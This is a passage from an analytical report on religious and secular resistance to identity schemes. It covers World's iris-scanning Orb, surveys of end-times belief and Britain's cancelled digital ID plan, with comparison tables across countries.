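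World could not easily agree to erase every trace of people who left, because they could then get a second World ID, and the credential would no longer prove that each holder is unique. Alberta gave a similar reason for refusing to exempt the Hutterites from its photo database.

Some religious objectors worry about permanence for reasons unrelated to hacking. Virginia Stevens refused Social Security numbers for her children partly because the children could not give the numbers up as adults. Someone who is scanned at 20 and comes to see the scan at 40 as a pledge to the Antichrist could delete the app and the photographs but could not take back the scan.

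### From free tokens to office video calls

World has grown steadily but much more slowly than its founders hoped. Time's *The Orb Will See You Now* reported that it had verified 12 million people by mid-2025, a pace Blania admitted was well behind schedule. Altman wanted 50 million by the end of that year. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* reported about 17.9 million in April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. By late July, Orbs had verified more than 18 million people, according to a company announcement carried by AAP (2026). World has therefore added under half a million people a month since mid-2025, slightly fewer than in its first two years, even though it had begun installing thousands of Orbs in American cities.

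According to the same announcement, more than 39 million people had joined World's network, over twice the number verified. The total membership is therefore a poor guide to how many people will accept an eye scan.

World's problem in 2025 was that few websites accepted its credential, but in April 2026 it announced several that would. Tinder was extending a Japanese trial to the United States and other markets, offering verified users a badge and five free boosts to make their profiles more visible. Docusign was working on a way for signers to show that they are not bots. World also launched a scheme that lets musicians reserve concert tickets for verified humans.

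The integration with the video-calling service Zoom, by contrast, confirms that a particular person is on the call. It compares the face photograph taken by the Orb with a new selfie and with the live video. World says that a match between all three confirms "the real, verified human who is expected". A photograph taken to show that somebody had not enrolled twice now also authenticates that person to colleagues. People who hold the precursor reading predict this kind of expansion. This case is milder than that of the Social Security number, since the photograph stays on the user's phone and the user has to start the check.

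World has also extended the credential to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people. In March 2026 it released AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their World ID to an agent (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). The identity company Okta is planning a related product that would let a service check whether an agent is acting for a human and limit how much that person's agents can do. If people do much of their shopping through agents, and shops accept only agents with a verified owner, proof of personhood could become necessary for ordinary purchases. No shop appears to require an Orb scan for this now.

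In October World introduced tools for banks and employers, which Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, describes as a defence against fraud. The Zoom feature became available to all of Zoom's business customers on October 18, and World named Bain Capital, Pantera Capital, VanEck Funds and two other firms as its first partners. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*, reports that Pantera and Bain Capital's crypto arm had also bought World's tokens, and that World named no bank as a customer. The list of partners is therefore weak evidence of demand from employers with no stake in the project.

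### Who would force anyone to "orb"?

A line in quotation marks under the headline of Torpey's article reads, "On a long enough timeline, you will be forced to orb." It appears without a speaker's name, so it can't be attributed to Altman or treated as company policy.

World says businesses decide what to ask of their users. Axios reported that each business chooses which of three levels of verification to require: a selfie, a government identity document or a visit to an Orb. Nusca (2026) reports in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that companies can also reserve the Zoom check for sensitive calls. People who will not have their eyes scanned could use a selfie or identity document instead, but only where the business allows it.

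An opinion writer in Splice Today described how a scan could become unavoidable without a law requiring it. Banks, airlines, government websites and employers would each adopt the check separately, and eventually "the machines just stop accepting anything else". The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup* reports that World hopes to support itself with fees from the applications that use its network, not from individuals. That gives World a financial reason to encourage more services to ask for proof.

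This remains a forecast. With about 18 million people verified worldwide, a bank that accepted only Orb scans would turn away almost all of its customers. Compulsion is more plausible in a single workplace. World markets its Zoom feature to employers with the line "We'll set up an Orb at your office". One check keeps the badge active for 24 hours, or for up to 30 days if the employer prefers. An American employee told to use it could ask for a religious accommodation, as Beverly Butcher did, and after *Groff v. DeJoy* the employer would need a good reason to refuse.

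The line alarms people who fear the Mark because it undercuts the assurance that nobody has to take part, which Fiji's central bank gave church leaders about the national ID. A believer can regard an optional scan as harmless for now, but a prediction that people will eventually have no choice adds the missing compulsion. That prediction is more persuasive when it seems to come from the technology's supporters. Tiago Sada, the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, compares public doubts about the Orb with early doubts about Apple's fingerprint reader, which took time to gain trust. Like the Fijian bank's comparison with M-PAiSA, this could sound like a warning to someone who expects the Mark to arrive as people gradually get used to such technology.

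### Christian readings of the Orb

American Christian writers linked Worldcoin to the Mark of the Beast almost immediately. Within days of the launch, Gilson (2023) published the commentary *ChatGPT CEO Unleashes ‘Worldcoin’ for ‘Global Democracy’* on the website The Stream. He thought Worldcoin "ticks at least three of the right boxes" for the Mark: globalism, rebellion against God, and the ability to buy and sell. He added that it was not an actual mark. He treated it as a reminder that the necessary technology exists and is growing, which is a precursor reading.

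Most of Gilson's article concerns power. He would rather trust a government than Tools for Humanity, because citizens can at least vote. He also challenged a suggestion by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, that if North Korea forced its people to scan their eyes, the accounts could be disabled afterwards. Buterin meant this as a safeguard, but Gilson asked what would stop whoever disabled those accounts from disabling anyone else's. This is a sensible question about any revocable credential, and a secular critic could ask it too.

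Gilson also found it suspicious that Altman, the man "more responsible than anyone else for AI fakery", was selling the remedy for it. In Revelation 13 the land beast deceives people with signs and then imposes the mark, so a reader who already distrusted Altman could see AI fakery as the signs and the iris scan as the mark. Gilson did not make that claim himself.

The New American, a magazine of the conservative John Birch Society, called World ID "an obvious guess" for the Mark in 2025. It based this on its claim that the Orb's creators had described the iris code as a digital passport without which people might be "denied passage to the Internet of the future". The article is mainly about surveillance and government control, and makes the comparison at the end, alongside one to *The Lord of the Rings*.

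The Orb's iris scan only partly matches the mark of the beast in Revelation. The iris code is a number derived from the body, but the scan leaves nothing on the hand or forehead, and users never have to recite the code. World hopes to include every human being, but no government requires the scan, and nobody needs the tokens to buy food. The original name, Worldcoin, probably made the match look closer than it was by suggesting a global currency tied to a body scan.

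Some Kenyans drew the same comparison on social media. Their posts show that the idea was circulating, but not how many people believed it or whether any of them turned down a scan. The American commentary has the same weakness, since neither Gilson nor The New American named anyone who had refused the Orb because of Revelation.

### A faulty bargain under Islamic law

An objection from Indonesia, the country with the most Muslims, concerns Islamic contract law rather than the end of the world. In a student thesis, *Penggunaan Iris Mata dalam Distribusi Aset Kripto Worldcoin dalam Perspektif Hukum Ekonomi Syariah*, Parira asks whether exchanging an iris scan for tokens is a valid contract. Parira interviewed seven Worldcoin users and compared the arrangement with the rules for *ju'alah*, in which one person promises a reward to whoever completes a task, such as finding a lost animal.

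Parira concluded that the exchange fails in three ways. The task is unacceptable because permanently giving up a biometric threatens life and honour, which Islamic law is meant to protect. The reward is defective because the token's value is extremely uncertain and the token does not meet the conditions for a lawful commodity that a national assembly of Indonesian religious scholars set in 2021. Finally, the parties did not truly consent, because most users had not received an adequate explanation beforehand. Parira called the outcome lopsided because users took on an irreversible privacy risk in return for a short-lived, volatile reward.

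World could address some of these objections by explaining the scan better and paying in ordinary money, or not paying at all. The complaint about giving up a permanent biometric, which is close to Soltani's point about identifiers that nobody can change, would be harder to answer. Still, people who accept Parira's reasoning object to the terms of a transaction, so a different design might satisfy them, whereas someone who believes that the scan pledges allegiance to the Antichrist would refuse it on any terms.

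The thesis is a legal argument, and its seven interviews are too few to show what Indonesian Muslims in general think. All the interviewees had used Worldcoin, so the interviews also give no evidence of why others avoided it.

### Payment and sign-ups

About 350,000 people in Kenya had signed up for Worldcoin by August 2023, when the government suspended the project, and Indonesian officials reported around 500,000 sign-ups in their country in 2025. Most Kenyans are Christian and most Indonesians are Muslim, so religious belief did not prevent large numbers of people from accepting an iris scan. However, those who signed up were only about 0.6 per cent of Kenya's population and 0.2 per cent of Indonesia's.

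Worldcoin's sign-up figures, unlike those for Aadhaar, set no useful upper limit on how many people refused. Hardly anybody needed a World ID, and most people never came near an Orb, so the 99 per cent of Kenyans who did not sign up cannot be counted as refusers. No one appears to have recorded how many people walked up to an Orb, heard what it did and left.

Payment also makes the sign-ups harder to interpret. BuzzFeed News described how Kudzanayi, a 32-year-old truck driver who needed money, came across three men with an Orb in a shopping mall. They were offering a T-shirt and a voucher for $20 worth of Worldcoin, which one of them said would rise by 500 per cent. By 2025 the reward in the United States was worth about $42. A person with strong objections might turn down the money, but someone with a vague unease about the Mark could easily decide it mattered more. The enrolment figures,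 like Aadhaar's, would include that person as a willing user.

Critics have called the payments essentially a bribe for sensitive data, according to The Conversation. MIT Technology Review found during the trials that the company's representatives had used deceptive marketing and failed to obtain meaningful informed consent. A high sign-up rate obtained this way is weak evidence that people approved of the scan, on religious or any other grounds. The token had lost about 95 per cent of its peak value by October 2026. Comparing sign-ups at the same places before and after sharp falls in its price could give some idea of how much the money mattered.

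### What the regulators objected to

Governments and courts have interrupted World's scanning in many countries. Their stated reasons concern consent, licensing and the handling of data.

| Place | Date | What the authorities did | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | August 2023 and May 2025 | The government suspended scanning, and the High Court later ordered the deletion of biometric data | Data security; consent obtained by offering tokens |
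| Spain | March 2024 | The data protection agency ordered a temporary halt | Complaints about poor information, scans of minors and difficulty withdrawing consent |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | The privacy commissioner ordered scanning to stop | "Unnecessary and excessive" collection of face and iris images |
| Indonesia | May 2025 | The communications ministry suspended World's registration | Operating under another company's registration; public complaints |
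| Philippines | October 2025 | The privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order | Tokens amounted to "undue influence", which made consent invalid |
| Thailand | October and November 2025 | Police and the securities regulator raided a scanning site, and the data protection authority later ordered deletion | Unlicensed trading in digital assets; data protection |

Some complainants may have had religious reasons, but the authorities did not need those reasons to act. In Kenya, where preachers had publicly linked the earlier Huduma Namba to the Mark of the Beast, the High Court's ruling on Worldcoin depended on how the payment affected consent. Kenya's electoral commission later began scanning voters' irises, so the state had no general objection to collecting iris scans.

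The rulings still gave religious objectors some of what they might have wanted. In Kenya and the Philippines, the authorities treated the money as pressure. That reasoning resembles Parira's complaint about consent. It would protect a poor believer tempted to act against conscience as well as someone who did not understand the scan. A deletion order can also help a person who regrets taking part, as long as it covers both the shares of the iris code and the copy on the phone.

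World could keep scanning eyes and still meet most of these demands by obtaining the licences, keeping minors away from the Orb, explaining the process properly and no longer handing out tokens. Hong Kong's commissioner went further and questioned whether World needed to collect face and iris images at all. That objection comes closest to the one a believer might raise about the scan itself, but the commissioner was judging whether the collection was proportionate to its purpose.

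## How common end-times belief is and what it predicts

About 100 million American adults think they are living in the end times, according to the largest recent survey. The known cases of Americans refusing identity systems for that reason are mostly individual court cases, such as the three that Amazing Facts cites. Pollsters have measured the belief fairly well, but they seldom ask about the Mark of the Beast and rarely follow respondents to see whether they refuse identity systems.

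### Different questions, different numbers

In April 2022 the Pew Research Center asked 10,156 US adults, "Do you believe we are living in the end times?" *How Religion Intersects With Americans' Views on the Environment* (Alper, 2022) reports that 39 per cent said yes and 58 per cent said no. The belief was most common among members of historically Black Protestant churches, at 76 per cent, followed by evangelical Protestants at 63 per cent. ChurchLeaders' *39% of Americans Believe the World Is Ending* gives lower figures for mainline Protestants (31 per cent), Catholics (27 per cent) and people with no religion (24 per cent). Since nearly a quarter of non-religious Americans said yes, many respondents were probably not thinking of the Book of Revelation.

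Pew also asked whether Jesus will return and whether the world will get worse until he does. Fourteen per cent of adults said yes to all three questions. Pew calls this group premillennialist. Their views come closest to the reading of Revelation that Hal Lindsey popularised, although Pew did not mention a world ruler or control of trade in these questions. Among people who pray daily, attend services weekly and consider religion very important, 37 per cent were premillennialist, The Baptist Paper reported. The share was 1 per cent among the least religious.

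In September 2025, YouGov's *The Rapture* asked 1,101 adult citizens about the end of the world predicted in the Book of Revelation. Fourteen per cent expected it in their lifetime, and another 32 per cent expected it later. In mid-2025, a team led by the psychologist Matthew Billet asked 1,409 Americans whether the world would end in their lifetime, without referring to scripture. About a third said it would.

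| What people believed | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| We are living in the end times | Pew, April 2022 | 39% |
| We are living in the end times, Jesus will return, and the world will get worse until then | Pew, April 2022 | 14% |
| The Rapture definitely or probably exists | YouGov, September 2025 | 41% |
| The end predicted in Revelation will come in my lifetime | YouGov, September 2025 | 14% |
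| The end predicted in Revelation will come, now or later | YouGov, September 2025 | 46% |
| The world will end in my lifetime | Billet's team, mid-2025 | about a third |

The highest figures come from questions that either set no deadline or don't mention scripture. The two 14 per cent figures are the better starting point for estimating fear of the Mark, though they measure different things and nobody knows how much the two groups overlap. Age patterns also depend on the wording. Billet's team found that younger people generally held stronger end-of-world beliefs, but in YouGov's poll only 8 per cent of adults under 30 expected the end described in Revelation to come in their lifetime, compared with 20 per cent of those aged 30 to 44. Many young people who expect the world to end may be thinking of war or climate change.

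YouGov also asked about a specific prediction, that the Rapture would take place on September 23, 2025, two days before the poll began. Of the 49 per cent of respondents who had heard the prediction, 5 per cent said they had thought it would definitely or probably happen, which is about 2.5 per cent of all adults. Some people may have been embarrassed to admit it afterwards. Even so, far fewer people believed in the date than in the Rapture, and 91 per cent of respondents thought that nobody alive knows when the world will end.

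Belief that the end times are near is also common in several Muslim-majority countries. In a survey published in 2012, the Pew Research Center asked Muslims in 23 countries about the Mahdi, a guide who in Islamic tradition will begin the final period before the Day of Judgment. In nine of those countries, at least half expected him to come in their lifetime, including 83 per cent in Afghanistan, 72 per cent in Iraq and 68 per cent in Turkey. The History News Network reports that an average of 35 per cent across 22 countries expected Jesus to return soon, and explains that he and the Mahdi will defeat the Dajjal together.

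Pew did not ask about the Dajjal or any technology, so its results do not show how many Muslims connect him with cameras or eye scanners. Turkey gives every citizen an identity number even though most of its people expect the last days to begin in their lifetime, so widespread end-times belief does not necessarily prevent a country from running a universal numbering system.

### Five beliefs about the end

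The most detailed study of what these expectations predict is *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026). The researchers developed a 25-item questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in Canada and the United States. After registering their hypotheses and analysis plan, they gave the questionnaire to 1,409 Americans in the main study, recruiting Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

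Earlier research mostly measured whether people thought the end was near. Billet's questionnaire measures that belief separately from four others: whether humans will cause the end, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, whether the respondent can influence it, and whether it will turn out to be good. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people took "the end" to mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the physical destruction of the earth.

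The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological risks included artificial intelligence and disinformation. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) lists three such actions: spending 10 per cent of US economic output on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

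The table combines findings reported by StudyFinds, Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026), and *Apocalypse now?*, a release from UC Irvine, Billet's university.

| Belief | How people who held it more strongly differed |
|---|---|
| The end is close | They saw risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | They saw risks as more severe and, according to UC Irvine, gave more support to extreme action |
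| God or another supernatural force will cause it | They gave less support to extreme action |
| I can influence it | They tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |
| It will ultimately be good | They tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |

These results contradict the common idea that people who expect the end soon stop caring about the future. It is also hard to predict someone's views from their denomination. Evangelicals scored higher than the other Christian groups on closeness and seeing the end as good, which went with more support for extreme action, but also on divine cause, which went with less. Muslims had the highest average scores on all five measures. People with no religion scored lowest on closeness and divine cause, but they were about as likely as everyone else to think that humans could cause a catastrophe.

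The researchers could not explain why people who welcome the end would support drastic measures to prevent it. They tested religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking, but neither accounted for the result. Part of the explanation may be that the list of extreme actions included both martial law, which strengthens a government, and revolution, which removes one. A person who hopes for a new world might support revolution for reasons unrelated to the risk in the question.

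This mixture also makes the results hard to apply to digital ID. Someone who expects the Antichrist to seize control of commerce could see martial law as part of the danger. That person might want strong action against AI but oppose any measure that gave the state more control over individuals, and the study's combined measure would not separate these two attitudes.

### How strong the link is

StudyFinds reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in how severe people thought a risk was, and about 16 per cent of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. If those figures describe the five beliefs taken together, the correlation with each outcome is about 0.4 (the square root of 0.15 is 0.39). That is a respectable result for a psychological survey but a poor basis for judging individuals. If the scores follow a bell curve, a person whose beliefs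 predict above-average concern would have above-average concern about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The 15 and 16 per cent figures don't cover support for extreme action, which is the outcome closest to policy and the one that belief in a divine cause predicted.

StudyFinds contrasts these figures with political conservatism, which explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in end-of-world beliefs. That comparison is misleading because the outcomes differ. The 6 per cent shows that people across the political spectrum expect the end, but it doesn't measure how well politics predicts their response to a risk. When the researchers compared beliefs and politics directly, controlling for conservatism and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood), the beliefs still predicted responses.

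The researchers assigned the risks at random but could not assign the beliefs, so an unmeasured trait might produce both the beliefs and the responses. The technology group, one of five, had only about 280 people, and its questions combined AI with disinformation, so the study is weak evidence about AI in particular. The researchers tested responses to risk only in the United States, and UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* says they did not test them directly in Canada. Most of the refusals of national ID systems happened in countries the study did not cover, including India, Greece and Russia.

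The study also measured attitudes rather than refusals. In the UC Irvine release, Billet said that beliefs about the Mark "undermine efforts at mass vaccination against COVID-19". Some people certainly refused vaccines because of those beliefs, but the survey asked about risks and extreme measures, so it cannot show how many. The PRRI–IFYC surveys come closer to measuring this, though they give only a rough upper limit on the number.

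### Climate change, Israel and AI

Pew's survey results appear to conflict with Billet's on whether expecting the end makes people more worried. Among Americans who thought they were living in the end times, 51 per cent called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62 per cent of those who did not. Premillennialists were the least concerned, at 40 per cent.

The two results are compatible. People who answered yes to Pew's single question could believe that the end is close, that God controls it, or both, and Billet's team found that these beliefs have different effects. Pew's comparison also does not adjust for politics. Only 17 per cent of Republican evangelicals considered climate change extremely or very serious, against 78 per cent of Democratic evangelicals. After adjusting for religion, age, education and other characteristics, Alper found a gap of 54 percentage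 points between the parties. The adjusted gap was 10 points between people with high and low religious commitment, and 5 points between evangelicals and the unaffiliated. That analysis did not include end-times belief, so the separate effect of that belief is unknown.

Black Protestants are the clearest example of why policy views can't be safely inferred from end-times belief. They were the group most likely to say that these are the end times, yet 68 per cent of them considered climate change extremely or very serious, twice the 34 per cent of evangelicals who did.

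Some believers give a theological reason for their lack of concern. Twenty-nine per cent of all evangelicals said that climate change was not a serious problem because God controls the climate, which resembles Billet's finding on divine cause. But slightly more, 34 per cent, gave a reason that need not be theological, saying that the world had much bigger problems.

End-times belief may not independently explain American evangelicals' support for Israel, even though many of them believe that the modern state fulfils biblical prophecy. Motti Inbari and Kirill Bumin, who study evangelical opinion, commissioned a survey of 3,800 evangelical and mainline Protestants in December 2025. They classed respondents as doctrinally evangelical if they strongly affirmed four core beliefs about the Bible, evangelism, Christ's death and salvation. Between 75 and 85 per cent of that group agreed with statements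 that the end times are here or near and that Israel fulfils prophecy. In Religion News Service's *Beyond the End Times*, Inbari and Bumin report that end-times belief did not independently explain support for Israel once they accounted for core doctrine, belief in God's covenant with Abraham, religious upbringing, ideology and other factors.

Two-thirds of the doctrinally evangelical respondents also said that their support came from caring about Jewish people today, not from the end times. This is weaker evidence, since people may describe their motives generously. The statistical result is also limited because churches often teach the covenant and the prophecies together, so controlling for one could hide part of the other's influence. Still, someone who knew only that these respondents expected the end times would probably have overestimated how much that belief shaped their politics.

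The same caution applies to religious worry about AI. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September 2025 survey of 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least monthly. Sixty-one per cent agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI’s influence on Christianity", 28 per cent disagreed and 11 per cent were not sure. Agreement was 67 per cent among people who held the same four evangelical beliefs and 55 per cent among other churchgoers.

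Lifeway's statement does not mention prophecy, and a churchgoer could agree with it out of concern about chatbots that give bad religious advice or pastors who no longer write their own sermons. Sixty-one per cent worried about AI's wider influence, but 44 per cent saw nothing wrong with a pastor using AI to prepare a sermon, so some people must have held both views. Christianity Today (2026) quotes a Lifeway representative who called caution "an instinctive reaction to new things", which would explain much of the concern without any belief in prophecies from Revelation.

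As a rough comparison, YouGov's poll let respondents choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 12 per cent picked robots or AI, 14 per cent picked a religious apocalypse and 51 per cent picked nuclear war. Both polls date from September 2025, so opinion about AI may have changed since.

### From 39 per cent to less than 1 per cent

No survey appears to have tracked whether people who believe in the end times go on to refuse an ID. A simple calculation can still show the gap between belief and refusal. It compares the 39 per cent of American adults who, according to Pew, believe they are living in the end times with the 0.6 per cent of Mizoram's population who, by the magazine Open's count, refused India's identity scheme in 2010. The calculation uses an American figure for belief because there is no comparable one for Mizoram. It also assumes that every refuser expected the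 end, and it ignores that Pew surveyed only adults while the Mizoram figure covers the whole population.

On those assumptions, about one believer in 65 refused. To become a recorded refuser, a person who expects the end has to pass through at least six further steps:

1. They must believe that Revelation foretells an actual mark that an identity system could impose. Pew's question did not ask about this, and many of the people who said yes may never have thought about it.
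2. They must connect the particular system in front of them with that mark, either as the Mark itself or as a precursor.
3. They must think that using the system now would be wrong. Beverly Butcher did, but Bryan Smith of Endtime Ministries does not.
4. They must actually need the system and have no acceptable alternative. Someone who can keep using an old card has no need to refuse the new one yet.
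5. They must refuse despite the cost, which may be a job, a pension or a food ration. Many of the Ghanaian parents who likened the COVID-19 vaccine to the Mark would still have accepted it for their children.
6. Somebody must count them and record that their reason was religious. Officials did this in Vairengte in 2014, but most enrolment figures give no reasons.

If half of the people at each step went on to the next, the share would fall from 39 per cent to 19.5, 9.8, 4.9, 2.4, 1.2 and finally 0.6 per cent. The one-half rate is invented, but it shows how a very common belief can lead to very few refusals even when no single step is unusual.

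Many other combinations give the same answer. If nine in ten people passed five of the steps, fewer than three in a hundred would have to pass the remaining one. The recorded total of 0.6 per cent is consistent with any of the steps being that one, but the effect of making the system compulsory depends on which it is. If few people connect the ID with the Mark, officials can expect few refusals even after compulsion, but if most objectors are avoiding the system by using an old card, compulsion could produce many refusals at once.

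General polls about ID cards cannot show whether end-times belief leads people to oppose them. In Verasight's *More Americans support national ID cards than oppose them*, 45 per cent of 1,000 US adults supported a national ID card in September 2025, 26 per cent opposed one and the rest were unsure. If opposition had nothing to do with end-times belief, about 10 per cent of adults would still hold both views, because 26 per cent of the 39 per cent who expect the end would oppose the card. A poll that found 10 per cent holding both views would therefore be no evidence that one led to the other. A pollster would have to ask the same people about each step from expecting the end to refusing the card, including whether they would accept it without a scan or a number, and then check who enrolled.

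## What separates refusal by a few from resistance that changes policy

A protest can change policy without anybody refusing a scan or a card. In Mizoram, fewer than one person in a hundred refused Aadhaar, some of whom suffered serious hardship as a result, and India kept the scheme. In Britain, almost three million people signed a petition against a national digital ID, and the government cancelled the plan in July 2026 before anyone had to refuse it. Some British opponents feared the Mark of the Beast, but the opposition was mostly secular.

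### Britain's digital ID plan

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced the UK's digital ID plan in September 2025 as a way to curb illegal work. He said that without a digital ID "you will not be able to work in the United Kingdom", according to Global Government Forum's *MPs urge UK government to rebuild trust following digital ID launch ‘fiasco’* (2026). The ID would sit on a phone and contain a name, date of birth, nationality or residency status, and photograph. By 2029 at the latest, employers would have to check it before hiring anyone, but retired people would not need one, according to Full Fact's *Is Labour on track to introduce mandatory digital IDs* (2026).

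The UK Parliament petition *Do not introduce Digital ID cards* gathered 2,984,193 signatures. It called the idea a step towards "mass surveillance and digital control" and did not mention religion. The government replied that people would over time use the ID for a range of public and private services. Tom Gilbreath's prediction that the ID would spread beyond employment therefore partly matched the government's own plan, though ministers said people would not need it for those other services.

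A second petition to the UK Parliament, *Stop mandatory Digital ID that attacks Christian faith and observance* (2025), submitted on September 27, 2025, cited Revelation 13, argued that accepting a compulsory ID would for many Christians mean denying Christ, and asked for religious exemptions under the Human Rights Act. Parliament rejected it in November on the ground that nobody would have to obtain the ID, and suggested signing the secular petition instead. The rejected petition never opened for signatures, so the 12 names on it don't measure its support. Christians who followed Parliament's suggestion were asking for an end to the scheme rather than an exemption from it.

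MPs debated the main petition on December 8. Robbie Moore, a Conservative, listed opponents in every large party, including Labour, according to Parallel Parliament's *Westminster Hall* (2025), a copy of the official record. Several speakers made arguments that religious objectors also make. Moore asked MPs to imagine the worst government they could in control of the system, a warning similar to Gilbreath's about a later Parliament. He also said that he was "not a tin of beans" and did not need a barcode. Damian Hinds feared that a single identifier would link every database, which is also Metropolitan Nektarios's complaint about the Greek Personal Number.

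In March 2026, Jim Shannon, an MP from Northern Ireland, asked whether the ID was the mark of the beast from Revelation or George Orwell's *1984* (Parallel Parliament, *Digital ID*, 2026). He also said, without giving a source, that 1.5 million people in Northern Ireland had rejected digital ID. That is half the number who signed the petition in the whole United Kingdom. Follett (2025) had already reported in *Premier Christianity* that some Christians wondered whether the plan was linked to end-times prophecy.

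By the time Shannon spoke, the government had retreated. In January 2026 ministers said employers could also accept an eVisa or the chip in a passport. Full Fact's *Digital ID* (2026) explained that they still insisted on a digital check. This gave an alternative to people who objected to one universal ID, but not to those who objected to digital records altogether. The government then presented the ID as a voluntary way to reach public services and included a bill for it in the 2026 King's Speech, which sets out planned laws.

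Andy Burnham cancelled the voluntary version as he replaced Starmer in July. The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026) confirmed in September that the government would not proceed, but noted that 275 private firms already provide digital identity services. AFP's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) reported that right-to-work checks remain mandatory. Biometric Update's *UK govt proceeding with GOV.UK and private sector digital ID plans* reported that the government is also continuing with its single login, its phone wallet and a digital driving licence. Alan Miller of the campaign group Together offered a secular equivalent of the precursor reading when he warned that such systems could become "a de facto digital ID through creeping expansion".

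Accounts differ on why the plan failed. *Burnham’s move to scrap UK’s digital ID plans earns cheers and criticism* (2026), an Al Jazeera report republished by the Dominican Republic Post, credits the petition with prompting the January retreat. Dunlop and Rutter, in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, say the plan failed because the prime minister's office developed it in secret, without a budget or a convincing explanation of how it would stop illegal work. Burnham had expressed doubts within days of the announcement, so he might have cancelled the scheme even if it had been more popular.

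Religious objectors have no role in either account. Even if one in five signatories had signed for religious reasons, the petition would have had about 2.4 million signatures without them, 24 times the number needed for Parliament to consider a debate.

### The cases compared

The table leaves out Namibia, which had not started issuing its cards by early October 2026. "None known" means that none appear in reports or court records of the case.

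| Case | Compulsory? | Lost by refusing | Bodily contact | Visible number | Issuer | Church leaders | Secular allies | Fallback route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consol hand scanner | Yes | Job | Hand scan | No | Employer | Butcher's pastor did not share his belief | EEOC | Keypad, denied to Butcher | Butcher won in court |
| Broome County finger imaging | Yes, for benefits | Cash aid and food stamps | Finger scan | No | State and county | None known | None known | "Good cause" exemption, denied | Objectors lost; state ended imaging for food stamps in 2012 for other reasons |
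| Northside school badges | Yes, on campus | Place at the school | None | Not reported | School district | None known | Rutherford Institute | Badge without a chip | Family lost; district dropped the badges |
| Aadhaar in Mizoram | For many services | Subsidies | Fingers, irises, face | Yes | Central government | Largest church urged cooperation | None known | Rations without a number for some | 94% enrolled by 2018 |
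| Aadhaar in Meghalaya | For many services | Subsidies, scholarships | Fingers, irises, face | Yes | Central government | A pastor helped organise opposition | Student and civil-society groups | Other documents for scholarships since 2025 | Slow enrolment, then 84% by 2026 |
| Greek Personal Number and card | Yes | Valid identity card from September 2027 | Two fingerprints, photograph | Yes | State | Divided | Some privacy objectors | Old card until September 2027 | Short delay; number kept |
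| Russian taxpayer number | Assigned automatically | Little since 2006 | None | Yes | State | Synod rejected the fear but sought an alternative | None known | Passport details | Right not to quote the number |
| Kenya's Huduma Namba | Planned, but barred by a court | Services, under the original plan | Fingerprints, photograph | Yes | State | Divided | Nubian Rights Forum | Existing documents | Court delays; next government replaced it |
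| Rwanda's digital ID | In effect, once old cards expire | Probably some services | Fingers, irises, face | Not reported | State | One pastor publicly supported it | None known | Old card until June 2027 | 4.4 million registered by mid-2026 |
| Fiji's national ID | No | Quicker service | Biometrics | Not reported | State and central bank | Some voiced end-times fears | Privacy critics | Existing documents | Draft law keeps it voluntary |
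| Vaccine passports | For some places and travel | Entry | Injection, unless a test was enough | No | Governments | Divided | Some politicians | Test, in some schemes | Temporary |
| World ID | No | Tokens, some online features | Iris and face | No | Company | None known | Privacy regulators | Depends on the business | Halted or restricted in several countries |
| British digital ID | For new jobs, until January 2026 | New jobs | Photograph | Not reported | State | Some congregations uneasy | MPs in most parties, rights groups | Passport chip or eVisa from January 2026 | Cancelled in July 2026 |

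Religious objectors have won exemptions in a few of these cases, while other governments and institutions have abandoned whole schemes. Exemptions depended less on the number of objectors than on the support of one influential institution. A federal agency sued on Beverly Butcher's behalf, and Russia's national church asked the state to accommodate people wary of taxpayer numbers. In both cases, an alternative also cost little.

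Schemes ended for reasons other than religious objections. The Northside district was losing money on its badges. Kenya and Britain each abandoned an ID after a new leader replaced the one who had launched it. Britain had spent only about £15 million of a planned £1.8 billion, and nobody yet depended on the ID. India would have found it harder to abandon Aadhaar in 2018, when over a billion people were enrolled.

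Timing also affects how many people can bear the consequences of objecting. About 4 per cent of Britain's population signed the petition, roughly seven times the share of Mizoram's people who refused Aadhaar in 2010. But signing a petition takes a minute, whereas a family that refused Aadhaar could lose its subsidies. Britain also has no recent habit of carrying identity cards. It ended its wartime cards in 1952 and scrapped another scheme in 2010, so opponents were defending the existing arrangement, while Greeks and Russians already had state identity documents.

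### Does scripture cause the refusal?

If scripture causes people to refuse, we would expect objectors to reject the features that Revelation 13 mentions and accept other official demands, and many did. Liberty Buchanan accepted photographs but not finger imaging. Kapzuala carried a voter card in Mizoram but refused an Aadhaar number. Butcher had worked for his employer for 37 years and had no obvious grievance that he could have been using Revelation to express.

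Resemblance to the passage is a much worse predictor of what happens to a scheme. Aadhaar survived, even though it fits the passage more closely than almost anything else in the table because it has a number, scans the body and was for a time a condition of keeping a bank account. The British government cancelled its plan, which involved a photograph on a phone.

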